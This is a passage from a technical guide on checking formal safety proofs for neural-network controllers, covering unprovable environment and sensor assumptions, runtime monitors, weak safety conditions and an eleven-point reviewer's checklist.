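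A matching hash is not enough if the device runs a converted copy, for example one with its weights rounded to save memory. The verifier should examine the file that the device loads. If that isn't possible, the proof needs a bound on how much the conversion changes the output.

### Premises that no lemma proves

No lemma can prove that the model of the environment is right. The vancomycin model, for example, assumes that the body behaves like a single container of blood, and the highway model assumes a limit on how hard each car can brake.

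ModelPlex can generate a monitor that checks, while the system runs, whether each observed change is one the model allows. Prebet and colleagues planned to use such a monitor for highway driving, but the simulator's behavior differed from the model so often that their shield would have been switched off most of the time. They instead checked only whether the state was still inside the invariant. This check can raise an alarm, but by then it may be too late to act.

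The proof also assumes a bound on sensor error, whether the bound enters the network half of a step or the environment half. In the crosswind example, raising the error from 0.25 to 0.3 raises the limit on position from 3 to 3.15. Readings could then reach 3.45, where the contract doesn't cover the network's behavior, so the proof fails altogether. Engineers have to get the bound from measurements, which cover only the conditions in which they were made.

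The safety condition can also be wrong. In the vancomycin proof, it only sets an upper limit on the concentration, so a network that always outputs a dose of zero would pass every check and leave the patient untreated. A car that always brakes would satisfy the highway condition. Such a proof needs accompanying evidence that the controller does its job.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who receives a joined proof can work through these points:

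1. **Safety condition.** Read it without the rest of the proof. Would a controller that does nothing satisfy it?
2. **Environment.** List the assumed limits on forces, delays and other vehicles, with the evidence for each. Find out what happens at run time if one of them fails.
3. **Sensors.** Check where the error bound comes from and whether the network half covers all the readings it allows.
4. **Initial states.** Confirm that at least one exists, that all of them satisfy every lemma, and that something ensures the real system starts in one.
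5. **Statements.** Compare the contract in the safety proof with the query the verifier received, including units, scaling, the order of inputs and strict inequalities. If one program generated both, note that program as trusted.
6. **Surrounding software.** Run several states through the deployed system and compare its actions with those in the proof.
7. **Coverage.** Ask for the solver's result on the coverage formula, and make sure that timeouts and "unknown" don't count as proved.
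8. **Verdicts.** Recheck the certificates with a separate checker and note what arithmetic it uses. Without certificates, run a second verifier, and record that both could be wrong.
9. **Rounding.** Compare the smallest margin in the proof with a bound on the device's numerical error.
10. **Files.** Compute the hash of the network on the device and compare it with the one in the proof. Do the same for the settings the verifier used.
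11. **Remaining assumptions.** Ask the theorem prover for a list of all the axioms and unfinished steps in the final theorem. Each one needs a named tool or person behind it.
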